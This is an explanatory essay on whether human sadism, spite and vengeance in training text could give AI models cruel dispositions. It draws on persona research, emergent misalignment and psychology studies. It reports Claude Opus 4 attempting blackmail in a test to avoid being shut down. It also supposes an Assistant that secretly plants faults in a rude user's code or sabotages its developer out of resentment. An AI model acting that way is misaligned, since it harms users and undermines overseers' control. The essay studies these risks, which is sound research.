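# Human Sadism, Spite and Vengeance in Training Text as a Source of Cruelty in AI Models

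## How language models learn characters from text, and why human cruelty may matter

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write from text that people have written. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To build a model, a developer first gathers a corpus, which is a very large collection of websites, books, news articles, forum discussions and computer code. A good deal of this writing describes real or fictional people hurting one another, and it often explains why they did so.

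A model might therefore acquire cruel motives from the human characters in its training text, as well as from the evil machines of science fiction. Three motives matter most: sadism (wanting others to suffer for its own sake), spite (wanting to frustrate what others want, even at a cost to oneself) and vengeance (wanting to harm someone for a wrong they are believed to have done). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives a reason to single out these motives. If a powerful system ends up with bad goals, the Center would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious, because a system that wanted to cause harm could bring about something worse than the destruction of everything of value.

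### Predicting a line of dialogue

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The developer gives the model the beginning of a document and adjusts it, over and over, so that it puts a higher probability on whatever word comes next. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* calls the result a supercharged autocomplete. Guessing that "mat" follows "the cat sat on the" takes very little. Guessing the murderer's name at the end of a detective novel takes a good deal more, and so does a case like this one:

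Ruth reports her neighbour Tom's bakery to the health inspectors over something trivial, and he loses the shop. A year later, on the morning of her daughter's wedding, Ruth's car won't start. She knocks on Tom's door and asks him to drive her to the church. Tom glances at the car keys hanging by the door and says...

"Sorry, mine's at the garage" is a good guess. If Ruth had instead lent Tom the money to save his shop in the opening, "Get in" would be the better guess, even though the last three sentences are the same. The guesses differ because Tom has an unstated grudge in the first version. To get that version right, a model also has to keep track of the fact that Tom's car is fine, and that he knows this but Ruth doesn't.

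Some made-up numbers show how the grudge affects the prediction. Suppose Tom refuses eight times in ten if he holds a grudge and once in ten if he doesn't. If the bakery episode makes a grudge 90 per cent likely, the chance of a refusal is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. If the loan makes a grudge only 5 per cent likely, the chance is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.14. A model need not do this arithmetic explicitly, but if nothing inside it represents the grudge, it will predict stories of this kind badly, and pretraining penalises each bad prediction.

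*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is an early and careful statement of the idea. In its account of writing, an author has beliefs and desires, forms an intention that fits them, and produces an utterance to carry out the intention. The corpus contains only the utterances, but the beliefs and desires determine which utterances appear together. Representing them internally therefore helps a model predict text, even though nothing in the corpus labels them. Andreas claims that models sometimes learn such representations, both of authors and of the people whom authors describe, and that these influence what the models write. In one sample he drew from a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a worker called Syd eats a colleague's lunch and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that the colleague will not notice. Andreas calls the representations partial and approximate,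 and he gives examples of models becoming incoherent.

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It has no character of its own, and will continue a sermon as a preacher and a ransom note as a kidnapper. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call any character that a model learns to simulate in this way a persona, whether it is a real person, an invented one or an AI system. In their example, from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a woman named Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. They point out that to produce this, the model has to represent what Linda and David each want, and also the implicit author telling the story. The implicit author matters for cruelty because the writer of a cruel character often loathes that character.

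### From base model to Assistant

Base models make poor products. When asked for the capital of France, one may reply "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. Understanding AI describes how researchers got around this by formatting the request as a script between a user and an assistant, and having the model write the assistant's next line. The model then answers as an assistant plausibly would, but the script doesn't specify whether this assistant is warm, sarcastic or robotic, or whether it resembles HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

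In post-training, developers train the base model further on dialogues of this form, typically first on good answers written by people and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of response that raters prefer. This produces the Assistant, the helpful AI character that users meet by default. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, compares the Assistant to Hamlet. We can discuss Hamlet's goals and temper although he does not exist, and we can discuss the Assistant's in the same way without taking a view on whether the underlying model has any.

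The persona selection model is a theory about how these stages fit together. It holds that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the language model is still simulating a character after post-training. If this is right, we can predict much of an AI assistant's behaviour from the Assistant's traits. Marks and colleagues of Anthropic, which makes Claude, credit the idea to Andreas and several later writers.

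On this theory, every post-training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a developer trains a model on wrong answers to medical questions. Someone who gives such answers might be malicious, joking or ignorant. Training gives more weight to characters who would answer that way and less to a competent, caring adviser, and this change can affect conversations that have nothing to do with medicine. This is the theory's explanation of emergent misalignment, the broad malicious behaviour that can follow further training on a narrow set of bad examples. The model shows these traits together because they occur together in its training text. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines a persona as a bundle of such correlated tendencies, and describes the Assistant as roughly a recombination of personas that already existed.

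Context changes what an example implies. Anthropic uses the analogy of a child, who becomes a bully by learning to bully but not by learning to play a bully in a school play.

One weakness of this reasoning is that the question "What sort of person would write this?" seldom has a single answer. A curt reply to a customer could come from a spiteful clerk or a tired one, and the theory does not specify in advance how much weight to give each. It is easy to find a character who fits the result after an experiment, so predictions made beforehand are a much better test of the theory than explanations made afterwards.

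How much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains is also unsettled, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. At one end of the range of views they describe, the underlying model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with goals of its own that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, it resembles an operating system, a neutral engine that runs the character and has no goals of its own. The closer a model is to an operating system, the more sense it makes to look for the origins of malice among the characters in the corpus. Very long reinforcement learning could weaken that reasoning by building goals that no character in the corpus had. *The Persona Selection Model* allows for this, and *A case for model persona research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on why it studies personas, lists personas too alien for human intuition as one way the research programme might fail.

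### Two accounts of where malice comes from

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic tested the model by giving it access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (Euronews, 2026).

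According to the persona selection model, a language model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. It then draws on examples of how AIs behave in its corpus, which include the Terminator and HAL. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, say the model most likely learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Anthropic's public summary of that work, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that post-training did not discourage the behaviour enough. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the general idea that a model learns from its corpus how AIs are expected to act and then acts that way.

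The second account accepts all of this and adds human characters as a further source. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei allows for both. He worries that stories of AI rebellion could shape a model's expectations about itself. He also writes that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations from human writing, and that a model might develop a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than whatever the mastermind is trying to achieve. *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents* discusses the influence of human characters at greater length. It argues that human psychology helps to predict models because they learn to simulate people, and that people invented locks and police because they don't reliably treat each other well. The essay gives much more space to friendship, love and duty, which the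 training text also records.

Marks and colleagues suggest that a model could give the Assistant a human motive for harm without drawing on depictions of evil robots. Most people believe they deserve moral consideration, so a model that builds the Assistant out of human material may represent the Assistant as believing this about itself. If the Assistant is also represented as believing that its developer made it do menial work without its consent, the model may predict that the Assistant would feel resentment, as a person in that position would. The Assistant might then sabotage the developer out of vengeance.

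Anthropic's blackmail case alone is not enough to choose between the two accounts. Machines that fight to stay switched on are familiar from science fiction, but threatening to expose an affair is a very old human crime, and a model could have learned it from many novels and court reports.

### The argument for human cruelty as a source

The second account rests on four premises.

1. The corpus records a great deal of human cruelty, and it records the motives along with the acts.
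2. Models learn to represent those motives.
3. The motives can pass from human characters to an AI assistant.
4. Developers cannot filter the motives out of the corpus completely or cheaply.

The first three premises together support the conclusion that a model could become cruel because of what people have written about people. The premise about filtering concerns the remedy, and someone who rejects it but accepts the rest will conclude that developers should filter cruelty out of their training text soon. If the premise holds, human cruelty is a harder problem than science fiction, because stories about murderous computers form a recognisable genre that a developer could try to remove, whereas a grudge like Tom's can turn up in almost any kind of writing about people.

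The story of Tom and Ruth suggests that representation is easy to establish, at least in principle, because a model that could not represent a grudge would predict the story badly. Transfer is much harder to establish. A sceptic can accept that the corpus is full of vengeful people, and that a model can represent every one of them, but still deny that this affects the Assistant's character, because post-training selects a character that is helpful and is an AI rather than a human like Tom.

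### Knowing a motive and having it

The sceptic's question depends on the difference between knowledge and disposition. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A crime novelist can know how a poisoner thinks without being inclined to poison anyone. A model likewise needs some grasp of vengeance to summarise *Hamlet*, or to tell a frightened user that an ex-partner's messages look dangerous. According to a Quanta Magazine article on emergent misalignment (2025), AI seems to separate good things from bad without seeming to prefer either.

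Andreas illustrates the difference between a model and the authors it imitates with an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe everything in both. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but each article has a single author and reflects what that author believes. A model trained on it must infer from an article's opening lines which kind of author is writing. It can then continue the article as any of them, although it is not itself any of these authors. Similarly, a model trained on text by cruel and kind authors can write as either, which leaves open which of them the Assistant will resemble.

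An Assistant that writes a chilling revenge story at a user's request is showing knowledge of vengeance and doing its job competently. But suppose a user insults the Assistant halfway through a programming job, and it quietly plants a fault in the code. If nobody asked for this, and the Assistant does it again under similar provocation but not with polite users, this deserves to be called a disposition to vengeance. The Assistant could pass many ordinary tests without showing it, because those tests contained no insults. Amodei makes the broader point that models behave differently under different circumstances, so a problem can arise in training and stay hidden in testing.

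"The model read about it" is a weak explanation of cruel behaviour, because the corpus also contains forgiveness, tax advice and poetry, and imitation could explain any of them after the fact. We still need to explain why one trait out of so many would become part of the Assistant's ordinary conduct, and under what conditions.

A disposition in this sense does not imply feelings. On the persona selection model, an Assistant that sabotages a rude user's code is playing a vengeful character, just as a helpful Assistant is playing a helpful one. The user's code is broken whether or not the model is playing a role, and Understanding AI concludes that role-play is no comfort when the model takes harmful actions.

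## What sadism, spite and vengeance are, and how they differ

Tom refuses to drive Ruth to her daughter's wedding, although his car is fine. If he wants her to be miserable, his motive is sadism. If he wants to wreck her plans, whether or not that makes her miserable, it is spite. If he wants to punish her over the bakery, it is vengeance. He could easily have all three motives at once, but each would lead him to treat other people differently, and a test that detects one of them in an AI model could miss the others.

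### Definitions

Sadism here means an intrinsic preference for others to suffer more, that is, wanting the suffering itself rather than something it brings about. The preference may be unconditional and apply to anyone, or it may depend on a belief, such as that the victim deserves it or belongs to a hated group. It doesn't require pleasure. A man who wants his brother's killer to suffer simply because he thinks it fair has a sadistic preference in this sense, even if the killer's suffering brings him no joy.

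The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as an intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what other agents want. Its three examples are spite towards anyone, vengefulness towards those who seem to have done wrong, and spite towards members of a particular group.

A person's wishes can be frustrated without that person suffering. Suppose a novelist's dying wish is for the world to read her last manuscript, and a rival burns it after the funeral. She will never suffer from this, so the rival's motive can be spite without sadism. By these definitions, someone who refuses to hurt a masochist just to frustrate him is also acting from spite, since a pure sadist would gladly hurt him. In practice the two motives usually occur together. Someone who plays loud music to spoil a neighbour's quiet evening normally also wants the neighbour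 to feel annoyed.

We identify sadism and spite by what a person wants, but vengeance by why they want it. An avenger wants to harm someone because he believes, correctly or not, that they have done wrong. His vengeance is a conditional form of sadism if he wants them to suffer, and of spite if he wants something they care about to be ruined.

Psychologists use some of these words more narrowly. *What is malevolence?*, an overview of research on harmful personality traits, quotes a definition of sadism as a tendency to enjoy causing or watching suffering. It is reasonable to ask people what they enjoy, but enjoyment is a poor criterion for an AI model. We can observe which outcomes a model chooses, but nobody can yet establish whether it enjoys anything. Enjoyment can also be misleading in people, since a fan of gory films enjoys watching pretend suffering but may be horrified by the real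 thing.

Definitions of spite usually add the requirement that the act harm the actor as well as the victim. Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014) use this requirement in *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, following biologists and economists. It distinguishes spite from ordinary aggression and makes the motive easier to detect, because someone who pays to make another person poorer is clearly not doing it for the money. The Center does not require harm to the actor, so scratching a stranger's car at night, with no risk of being caught, could count as spite under its definition but not under the one Marcus and colleagues use.

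Vengefulness is also related to retributivism, the respectable moral view that wrongdoers ought to suffer even if no further good comes of it. *What is malevolence?* points out that people can hold this view for purely intellectual reasons, without being vengeful.

### Harm without malice

Much harm involves none of the three motives. We can test whether an agent is malicious by offering it everything else it might want while sparing the victim. The table applies this test to Tom. Each row gives a possible reason for his refusal and a change that would make him relent if that were his only reason.

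| Why Tom refuses | What would make him relent |
|---|---|
| He would rather finish his breakfast (indifference) | Ruth offers to drive his car herself |
| He wants £200 for the trip (harm as a means) | Ruth pays |
| His wife has told him not to help (obedience) | His wife changes her mind |
| He wants Ruth to think twice before reporting anyone again (deterrence) | Ruth is about to emigrate, and nobody else will hear of his refusal |
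| He blames her for the loss of his shop (vengeance) | He learns that someone else made the report |
| He wants to thwart her (spite) | He learns that she secretly hopes to miss the wedding |
| He wants her to be upset (sadism) | He learns that she has taken a sedative and will feel nothing |

If Tom were spiteful, the sedative would not change his mind, because Ruth would still want to go. If he were vengeful, her £200 would not change his mind either, unless he came to see it as compensation for the shop. Real people have mixed motives, so a single change may only weaken their resolve.

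### Four hard cases

A torturer under orders may only want to keep his job. Forbidding him to continue would tell us little about whether he is a sadist, since a sadist who fears his superiors would stop too. A better test is to tell him that he may stop without penalty, or to give him a painless way to get the same confession. If he still prefers the painful method, or carries on after the prisoner has told him everything, neither obedience nor the need for information can explain it.

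Online trolls provoke strangers for no obvious gain. Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus (2014), in *Trolls just want to have fun*, gave personality questionnaires to 1,215 people in two online studies. In the first, 5.6 per cent of 418 Americans chose trolling as their favourite activity in comment sections, and this group had the highest sadism scores. In the second, scores on a short trolling questionnaire correlated at 0.68 with sadism (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), 0.55 with psychopathy (callous and reckless disregard for others) and only 0.18 with narcissism. Some of the link with sadism was inevitable because the questionnaires overlap. The trolling questionnaire has an item about enjoying spoiling other players' games, and the sadism questionnaire has one about enjoying torturing characters in games.

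Trolls have other motives. Buckels and colleagues cite interviews in which Wikipedia trolls mentioned boredom, attention and revenge, and *Troll story* adds a taste for dominance. To separate the motives, we could tell a troll that the person he has reduced to tears is a computer program. A troll who wanted someone to suffer would stop enjoying himself, but one who wanted an audience could carry on as long as his friends were laughing.

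**A believer who wants sinners to suffer forever.** Many people believe in hell without wanting anyone to go there. If God pardoned everyone, a believer who had only deferred to divine justice would be relieved, but one who wanted the punishment would feel cheated. Deterrence can't explain wanting the torment to continue after nobody is left to deter. If the believer would release someone who turned out to be innocent, the motive is vengeance, not a general wish for suffering. Such a person may be gentle with everyone else and take no pleasure in the thought of hell, in which case they would not be a sadist in the psychologists' sense. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites eternal torment as an extreme form of retribution, and as a sign that the evolutionary pressures behind a motive don't fully predict what it will become.

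In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing. Marcus and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Pillutla and Murnighan in which some players would still receive a small payment if they refused. When refusing would bring them $1 and they believed the proposer knew this, more than a third of players rejected $2 out of $20, giving up $1 to stop the proposer from getting $18.

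To measure how much spite this takes, suppose that the player wants to maximize *x* − *sy*, where *x* is the player's own money, *y* is the other player's money and *s* is the strength of the player's spite. Accepting is worth 2 − 18*s* and rejecting is worth 1, so rejecting is better if *s* is above 1/18. At that threshold, the player would give up about six cents to deprive the other of a dollar, which is fairly mild spite. Marcus and colleagues also mention someone who would rather have $4 while the other player gets $1 than have both get $5, which requires *s* to be above 1/4.

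The formula doesn't explain why a player is spiteful. In the experiment, players were angriest when they knew that the division was unequal and thought the proposer knew what they would get by refusing. Their anger predicted rejection better than their judgement that the offer was unfair. That looks more like vengeance for an insult than general spite. One could test this by letting a lottery choose the division. A vengeful player would then have nobody to blame and should take the $2, but a generally spiteful player would still refuse. Another version could let the proposer keep the $18 even if the player refuses. Refusing would then hurt only the player, so anyone who still refused would be protecting their pride.

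### Sadism in ordinary people

Questionnaires don't show whether people who say they enjoy hurting others would do it. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) tested this in two experiments, each with 71 psychology students.

In one experiment, students chose among four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. The bugs were called Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and the killing machine was a coffee grinder that made a crunching noise. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. About 27 per cent of the students chose to kill the bugs themselves, and this group had the highest average sadism score. Students with high sadism scores who chose to kill bugs also reported more pleasure afterwards than high scorers who chose another job. Low scorers showed no such difference.

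In the other experiment, students played a reaction game and could blast their opponent with noise after winning a round. The opponent was fictitious and never chose to blast them, so they had nothing to avenge. When blasting took no extra work, psychopathy predicted aggression about as well as sadism did. Other students had to earn each blast by counting letters in pages of nonsense text. This is close to an ideal test of an intrinsic motive, because the only thing they gained from the work was the chance to harm someone. Sadism was the only trait that still predicted how often they did the work.

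The evidence for this last result is weaker than it sounds. When the researchers controlled for the other traits and gender, the link with sadism had a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there were really no link. When they left gender out, it rose to 0.14. The link between sadism and the choice to kill bugs was significant only with controls for gender and fear of bugs. Later papers such as *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* nonetheless repeat, without qualification, the finding about working to hurt people. The experiments make it plausible that some ordinary people will go to some trouble to hurt a stranger, but we would need a much larger study to know how many.

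### Spite and revenge

Marcus and colleagues built a questionnaire about acts that harm both the person doing them and someone else, such as wasting one's own time in a parking space to keep another driver waiting. They tried 31 items on 946 students, kept the 17 that best separated spiteful people from the rest, and checked those on 297 other adults. Spitefulness was most closely related to callousness, with correlations of 0.65 among the students and 0.71 among the other adults. It also correlated with aggression (0.52 and 0.58), and people prone to guilt tended to be less spiteful (−0.51 and −0.48). All the data were self-reported.

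Economic games avoid that problem, and suggest that a minority of people are consistently spiteful. Marcus and colleagues cite estimates of 20 and roughly 25 per cent. The higher figure comes from *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, by Kimbrough and Reiss, who gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others at no cost and without their victims knowing. Most people did either no harm or as much as they could. In another game that Marcus and colleagues describe, players who had cheated their partners then paid to punish players who had cooperated. It is hard to call this vengeance, because the cooperators had done nothing wrong.

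These results seem to conflict with the Center on Long-Term Risk's judgement that a general, unconditional wish to do great harm to others is rare. The stakes probably explain much of the difference, since taking a few dollars from a stranger in a laboratory does far less harm than ruining a stranger's life. By contrast, the Center considers the desire to punish wrongdoers ubiquitous.

People also blur the boundary between spite and vengeance in their own minds. *Spitefulness and envy* (Zeigler-Hill, Vonk and colleagues, 2025) connects spitefulness with a self-centred view of fairness, in which people care about how others treat them but not how they treat others. A spiteful person with this view may sincerely feel they are avenging a wrong.

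Human vengeance probably exists because it deters people from attacking those who hit back. But *Revenge* (Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, 2019), a review of the evidence, concludes that deterrence may be among the least important of avengers' immediate motives. People often cite deterrence when asked to justify themselves, but when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another one. In games, they take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again. Vengeful people also often feel less safe than others, which is odd if revenge is supposed to protect them.

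Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated vengeance from deterrence by letting people pay for punishments that the wrongdoer would never find out about. A hidden punishment does damage but can't teach anyone a lesson. People were readier to punish when the wrongdoer would know, and *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* treats this as evidence that punishers care about consequences as well as what the wrongdoer deserves. But an avenger may want the wrongdoer to know who punished them and why, even if it deters nothing. The Count of Monte Cristo makes sure his enemies know who ruined them and why, and he isn't trying to improve their future conduct. So a preference for open punishment could reflect a wish to deter, or a kind of vengeance that includes wanting the wrongdoer to understand.

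Questionnaires have the same problem. *What is malevolence?* reports a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries about harmful traits. Nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 per cent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. Psychologists use the first statement to measure sadism and the second to measure spite, but someone thinking of a violent ex-husband could agree with both out of vengeance.

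### Dark traits and what they share

Personality researchers group sadism with psychopathy, narcissism (self-importance and entitlement) and Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation of others) as the Dark Tetrad. People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, and also on spitefulness. Moshagen and colleagues have proposed that a single general factor, called D, underlies all such traits, much as general intelligence is supposed to underlie performance on different mental tests. They describe D as a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, even when this harms others or is meant to harm them, along with beliefs that justify it.

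If the persona selection model is right, these correlations could mean that training a model to be manipulative also makes it crueller. But D can predict this only roughly, because a swindler who is indifferent to his victims' suffering and a bully who wants his victims to suffer could both score high. The traits also don't always go together. In the second trolling study, for example, narcissism had almost no relation to the enjoyment of trolling. *What is malevolence?* therefore recommends studying individual traits as well as the general factor, which doesn't fully capture any of them.

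### The same motives in a powerful agent

Strength, attention and lifespan limit the harm that most malicious people can do. A powerful AI system might not have these limits, so its motive would matter more.

An unconditional sadist could target anything capable of suffering. It would always want more suffering, so it would have a reason to keep its victims alive and, if it could, to create new ones. A conditional sadist would target only those who met its condition, but it would start targeting others if they came to meet it.

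A spiteful agent could target anyone who wants something, and it would need to know what they want. Killing everybody would frustrate most people's strongest wish, to stay alive, but would leave nobody to thwart. The definition of spite doesn't settle whether such an agent would do that or prefer to keep people alive and go on thwarting them.

Vengeance is the narrowest of the three, and it can end, since someone who wants an eye for an eye should be content with one eye. But the avenger decides who is guilty and how much punishment they deserve. An AI system that resented its developer might blame a few executives, or everyone who had ever used it, and it might treat attempts to stop its revenge as new offences. Even after taking revenge, most people don't feel good, according to the Association for Psychological Science, and the psychologist Mario Gollwitzer thinks revenge generally has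 a low chance of satisfying the avenger.

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies these traits because its mission is to prevent powerful AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Its earlier experimental work focused on suffering caused by conflict between agents. It now also considers systems that might want to create suffering for other reasons, so it gives more weight to sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness.

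Its argument about conflict applies even to an agent that has no interest in suffering as such. Two rivals usually do better by making a deal than by fighting, because fighting destroys things that both value. Spite makes the losses from fighting seem smaller. In the earlier formula *x* − *sy*, with *s* at one half, a war in which each side loses 10 units feels like a loss of only 5 to the spiteful side, because it values the rival's loss at 5. Spite also makes victory more attractive, since victory leaves the rival with less. The Center adds that spite could prevent well-behaved AI systems from forming alliances against dangerous ones.

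The Center concentrates on preferences because they are likely to last. An agent may change its plans when circumstances change, but it has a reason to protect what it ultimately wants. If developers failed to give a system good goals but kept it free of spite, that partial success might therefore last. Spite could enter through several routes in training, including imitation of people who retaliate when it does them no good. The Center studies human spite partly to learn what training data might contain.

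The Center is not confident that this will work. Developers would need tests that distinguish a spiteful agent from one that punishes cheating for good reasons, and others might offer worse deals to an AI they knew to be less spiteful. On balance, the Center thinks reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

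## What written records contain of human cruelty and its motives

Suppose Ruth begs her neighbour Tom for a lift to her daughter's wedding, and he lies to avoid helping her because he blames her for the loss of his shop. Both later write about that morning. Ruth writes that he lied to her face, for no reason she could think of, and that she missed her daughter's vows. Tom writes that the woman who cost him his shop turned up on his doorstep wanting a favour. Predicting the rest of Ruth's account requires a model to learn what betrayal does to its victim, whereas predicting the rest of Tom's requires it to learn how a man with a grudge thinks, including how he will justify himself and what he may do the next time she needs help.

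The argument's first premise is that the training text records a great deal of cruelty and its motives. Two accounts of the same refusal can teach a model very different things, so we need to know who is speaking in cruel texts, whether they condemn the cruelty, and whether they describe the motive as someone who felt it.

### Who tells the story

The table gives rough answers for ten kinds of text. Every row has exceptions.

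| Kind of text | Who usually speaks | Does the text condemn the cruelty? | Does it give the motive from the inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor testimony | The victim | Yes | No, the victim has to guess |
| Trial records | Witnesses, lawyers and the accused | Yes, if the court convicts | Sometimes, but the accused has reasons to lie |
| Perpetrators' speeches, letters and diaries | The perpetrator | No | Yes |
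| Histories of genocide and torture | A scholar | Usually | Only in quotations |
| Manifestos | The attacker | No | Yes, at length |
| Online harassment | The harasser | Seldom | Often only by implication |
| Revenge stories on forums | The avenger | Seldom, and readers may applaud | Yes |
| True crime | A journalist | Yes | In quoted confessions |
| Fiction with human villains | A narrator, or the villain | Usually, but often only by implication | Often |
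| Religious and legal texts that endorse retribution | A lawgiver or theologian | No | Yes, as a justification |

Leading developers don't publish their training corpora, so outsiders usually can't check whether they include a particular book. But people quote, summarise and argue about the famous examples on so many web pages that a model is likely to learn about them anyway.

Primo Levi's memoir of Auschwitz, *If This Is a Man* (1947), shows how little a victim may learn about a guard's motive. Levi, desperately thirsty, breaks off an icicle outside a window, and a guard snatches it away. When Levi asks why, the guard replies that there is no why here. The passage conveys Levi's thirst and helplessness, but the guard may have been a sadist, or bored, or enforcing a rule.

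Perpetrators often explain themselves, but what they say depends on who is listening. In the 1960s, West German prosecutors questioned former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit that had shot tens of thousands of Jews in occupied Poland. One of them, a metalworker, said that he had shot only children, because the man beside him was shooting the mothers and he had told himself that the children could not live without them. The historian Christopher Browning based *Ordinary Men* (1992) on statements from 125 of these policemen. In October 1943, Heinrich Himmler spoke to fellow SS officers in Posen, with no prosecutor to fear. He told them that they had a moral right to kill a people who wanted to kill them, and that they had remained decent while doing it.

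Manifestos and revenge stories are probably the plainest first-person accounts of vengeance, because their writers want strangers to take their side. The man who murdered six people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 left an autobiography of more than a hundred pages. He blamed women for rejecting him and called the attack his "Day of Retribution". Forum users mostly tell milder stories, and Reddit has communities for them. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) quotes a web page that advises readers to send a man a photo of a fake positive pregnancy test, copy in his girlfriend, then sit back and relax.

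Harassers write for an audience that already agrees with them, so they seldom explain why their target deserves the abuse. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) reports that five of 200,000 documents sampled at random from Dolma, a public corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), came from Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for organised harassment. At that rate, the roughly five billion documents in Dolma that aren't computer code would include about 125,000 pages from the forum, although five is a small number to scale up. The paper also describes forum threads that had lost the breaks between posts and looked like the work of a single author. In such a thread, an insult and the reply to it seem to come from the same person, which makes it harder for a model to infer what each person wants.

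Some pages record cruelty without condemning or explaining it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from a web corpus. It contains the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota; a remark that such postcards were popular souvenirs; and an invitation to join the conversation.

True crime journalists condemn the killer but also quote him. In Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* (1966), Perry Smith says of the Kansas family he helped to murder that they had never hurt him as other people had all his life, and that perhaps they were the ones who had to pay for it. This is vengeance against people he knew to be innocent, which a model that had learned only the textbook definition of vengeance would not predict.

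Fiction writers and playwrights can give a villain's thoughts directly, and they often leave readers to condemn him. The narrator of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Cask of Amontillado" walls up an acquaintance alive to avenge an insult he never describes, and nobody in the story tells him he is wrong. Even a villain's own account may not establish his motive. Iago, who destroys Othello, tells the audience that Othello passed him over for promotion and may have slept with his wife. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge thought that Iago's malice had no motive and that he had hunted for these excuses.

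Religious and legal texts differ from all of these because many readers treat them as authorities on how to behave. Exodus demands an eye for an eye, which commentators often read as a limit on revenge. Tertullian, a Christian writer of about AD 200, expressed a conditional form of sadism when he looked forward to the Last Judgment and wondered which of the burning kings and persecutors he would most enjoy watching.

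### Why victims and perpetrators disagree

Ruth's bewilderment and Tom's sense of grievance are typical. For *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990), the psychologist Roy Baumeister and two colleagues had people write about being angered by someone and about angering someone else. When writing about angering someone, people generally described their actions as understandable, and as an isolated incident that was now over. When writing as victims, they tended to call the other person's behaviour arbitrary or gratuitous, and to describe continuing harm. These were everyday quarrels, so we can't tell from the study how far the same holds for torture or murder.

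If both sides tally harm in this way, even strictly proportionate revenge will escalate. Suppose each side thinks the harm it suffers is twice as large as the other side thinks it is. Tom does Ruth an injury that he rates as 1 and she rates as 2. She repays him with what she considers 2, which he experiences as 4. He then returns what he considers 4, which she experiences as 8. Each can honestly write an account in which the other is the aggressor, so a corpus that contains both accounts won't include an admission from either of them to having started it.

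Baumeister argued in his book *Evil* (1997) that people explain atrocities with a "myth of pure evil", in which the perpetrator hurts innocent people for sadistic pleasure. According to a review reproduced on the website of the book's publisher, Macmillan, he argues instead that most violence comes from the same sources as other behaviour, such as ambition, fear, pride and idealism. *Evil* treats sadism as real but as only one of several roots. An abstract from NCJRS (1997), a US government library on crime, lists one chapter on greed and ambition and another on egotism and revenge. Baumeister, Smart and Boden (1996), in *Relation of Threatened Egotism to Violence and Aggression*, had already concluded from a review of research that violence most commonly follows when someone disputes a person's very high opinion of himself. Such violence is close to vengeance for an insult.

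The myth also portrays victims as entirely good, as *Eroding the Myth of Pure Evil* (2022) points out in a discussion of victims who become perpetrators. People who take revenge don't fit this picture, because they are usually victims themselves, or believe they are.

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai go further than Baumeister. They reviewed records of war, torture, genocide and homicide, and Rai reports in Quartz's *Most violence in the world is motivated by personal morality* that the perpetrators acted mainly from moral motives, feeling that what they were doing was right. On this theory, people hurt others to punish a wrong, defend their honour or keep someone in their place, and they needn't enjoy it. In an essay excerpted in *How Could They?*, Rai notes that it can be right to jump into icy water to save a drowning stranger, although nobody enjoys it.

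A theory like this is easy to make true by stretching the word "moral". A reviewer in Times Higher Education complains that Fiske and Rai lump together a vast range of practices as virtuous violence, including painful initiation ceremonies that families hold out of love. Their publisher's description on NetGalley (2014) applies the theory to both the heroes of the *Iliad* and a mother who smacks her child. In *The dénouement*, Fiske and Rai (2014) concede that they can't measure what proportion of violence is morally motivated from the available data, so the "most" in their claim is an impression from wide reading.

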